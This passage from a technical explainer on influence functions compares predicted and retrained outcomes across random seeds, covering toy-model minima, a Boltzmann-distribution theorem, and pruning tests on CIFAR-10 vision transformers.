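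The earlier model with minima at $-1$ and $+1$ shows the problem. Suppose its starting points are spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so that half the runs end at each minimum. Moving every start by $-0.02$ sends 60% of the runs to $-1$, which raises the average query loss from 2.5 to 2.9. But after long training, almost every run has a derivative near zero, so shifting the trained models by their estimated displacements predicts no change. Averaging over a few hundred runs would not help, because only starts extremely close to zero have large derivatives.

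A second theorem in the same paper models the final parameters with a Boltzmann distribution, which makes low-loss parameters more probable. As the distribution concentrates on the global minima, influence functions give the small parameter shift that best matches the distribution without $z$. But the theorem assumes that $z$ has the same loss at every global minimum, so removing $z$ cannot favour one minimum over another.

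### Tests against retraining

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 networks on the concrete-strength data and used unrolling to predict the results of removing a fixed 10% of the examples. The predicted distribution was closer than the original to the retrained one, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. In further tests against retraining, only unrolling captured changes in variance well.

They also argue that the low correlations in leave-one-out tests come from noise. To check this, they removed each of four training examples in turn, retrained with 500 seeds each time, and compared the average output for one query with the average that unrolling predicted. The seeds for the original and retrained models were independent. The correlation was close to zero for individual models but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. This fits the calculation at the start of this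 section. The evidence is thin, though, because with only four points, unrelated values would reach a correlation of 0.9 about one time in twenty.

Their largest pruning test compared single-run and averaged scores. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used influence functions to choose 5,000 training images whose removal should lower the validation loss. In one version, each seed had its own list based on its own model, while in the other, all ten seeds shared a list based on the average scores. They then retrained with the original seeds. Both versions improved test accuracy, but the shared list improved it more on average.

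If influence functions had captured what was particular to each run, retraining with the same seeds should have favoured the individual lists. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict average effects better than effects in a single run. They suggest that a single run is hard to predict because training is chaotic and because removing an image can shift the batches, so that the run uses every later image at a different step. Setting the image's weight to zero avoids the shift but not the chaos. The comparison tested only influence functions, so it does not show that averaging would also beat an exact derivative such as MAGIC's in a smooth run with a fixed seed.
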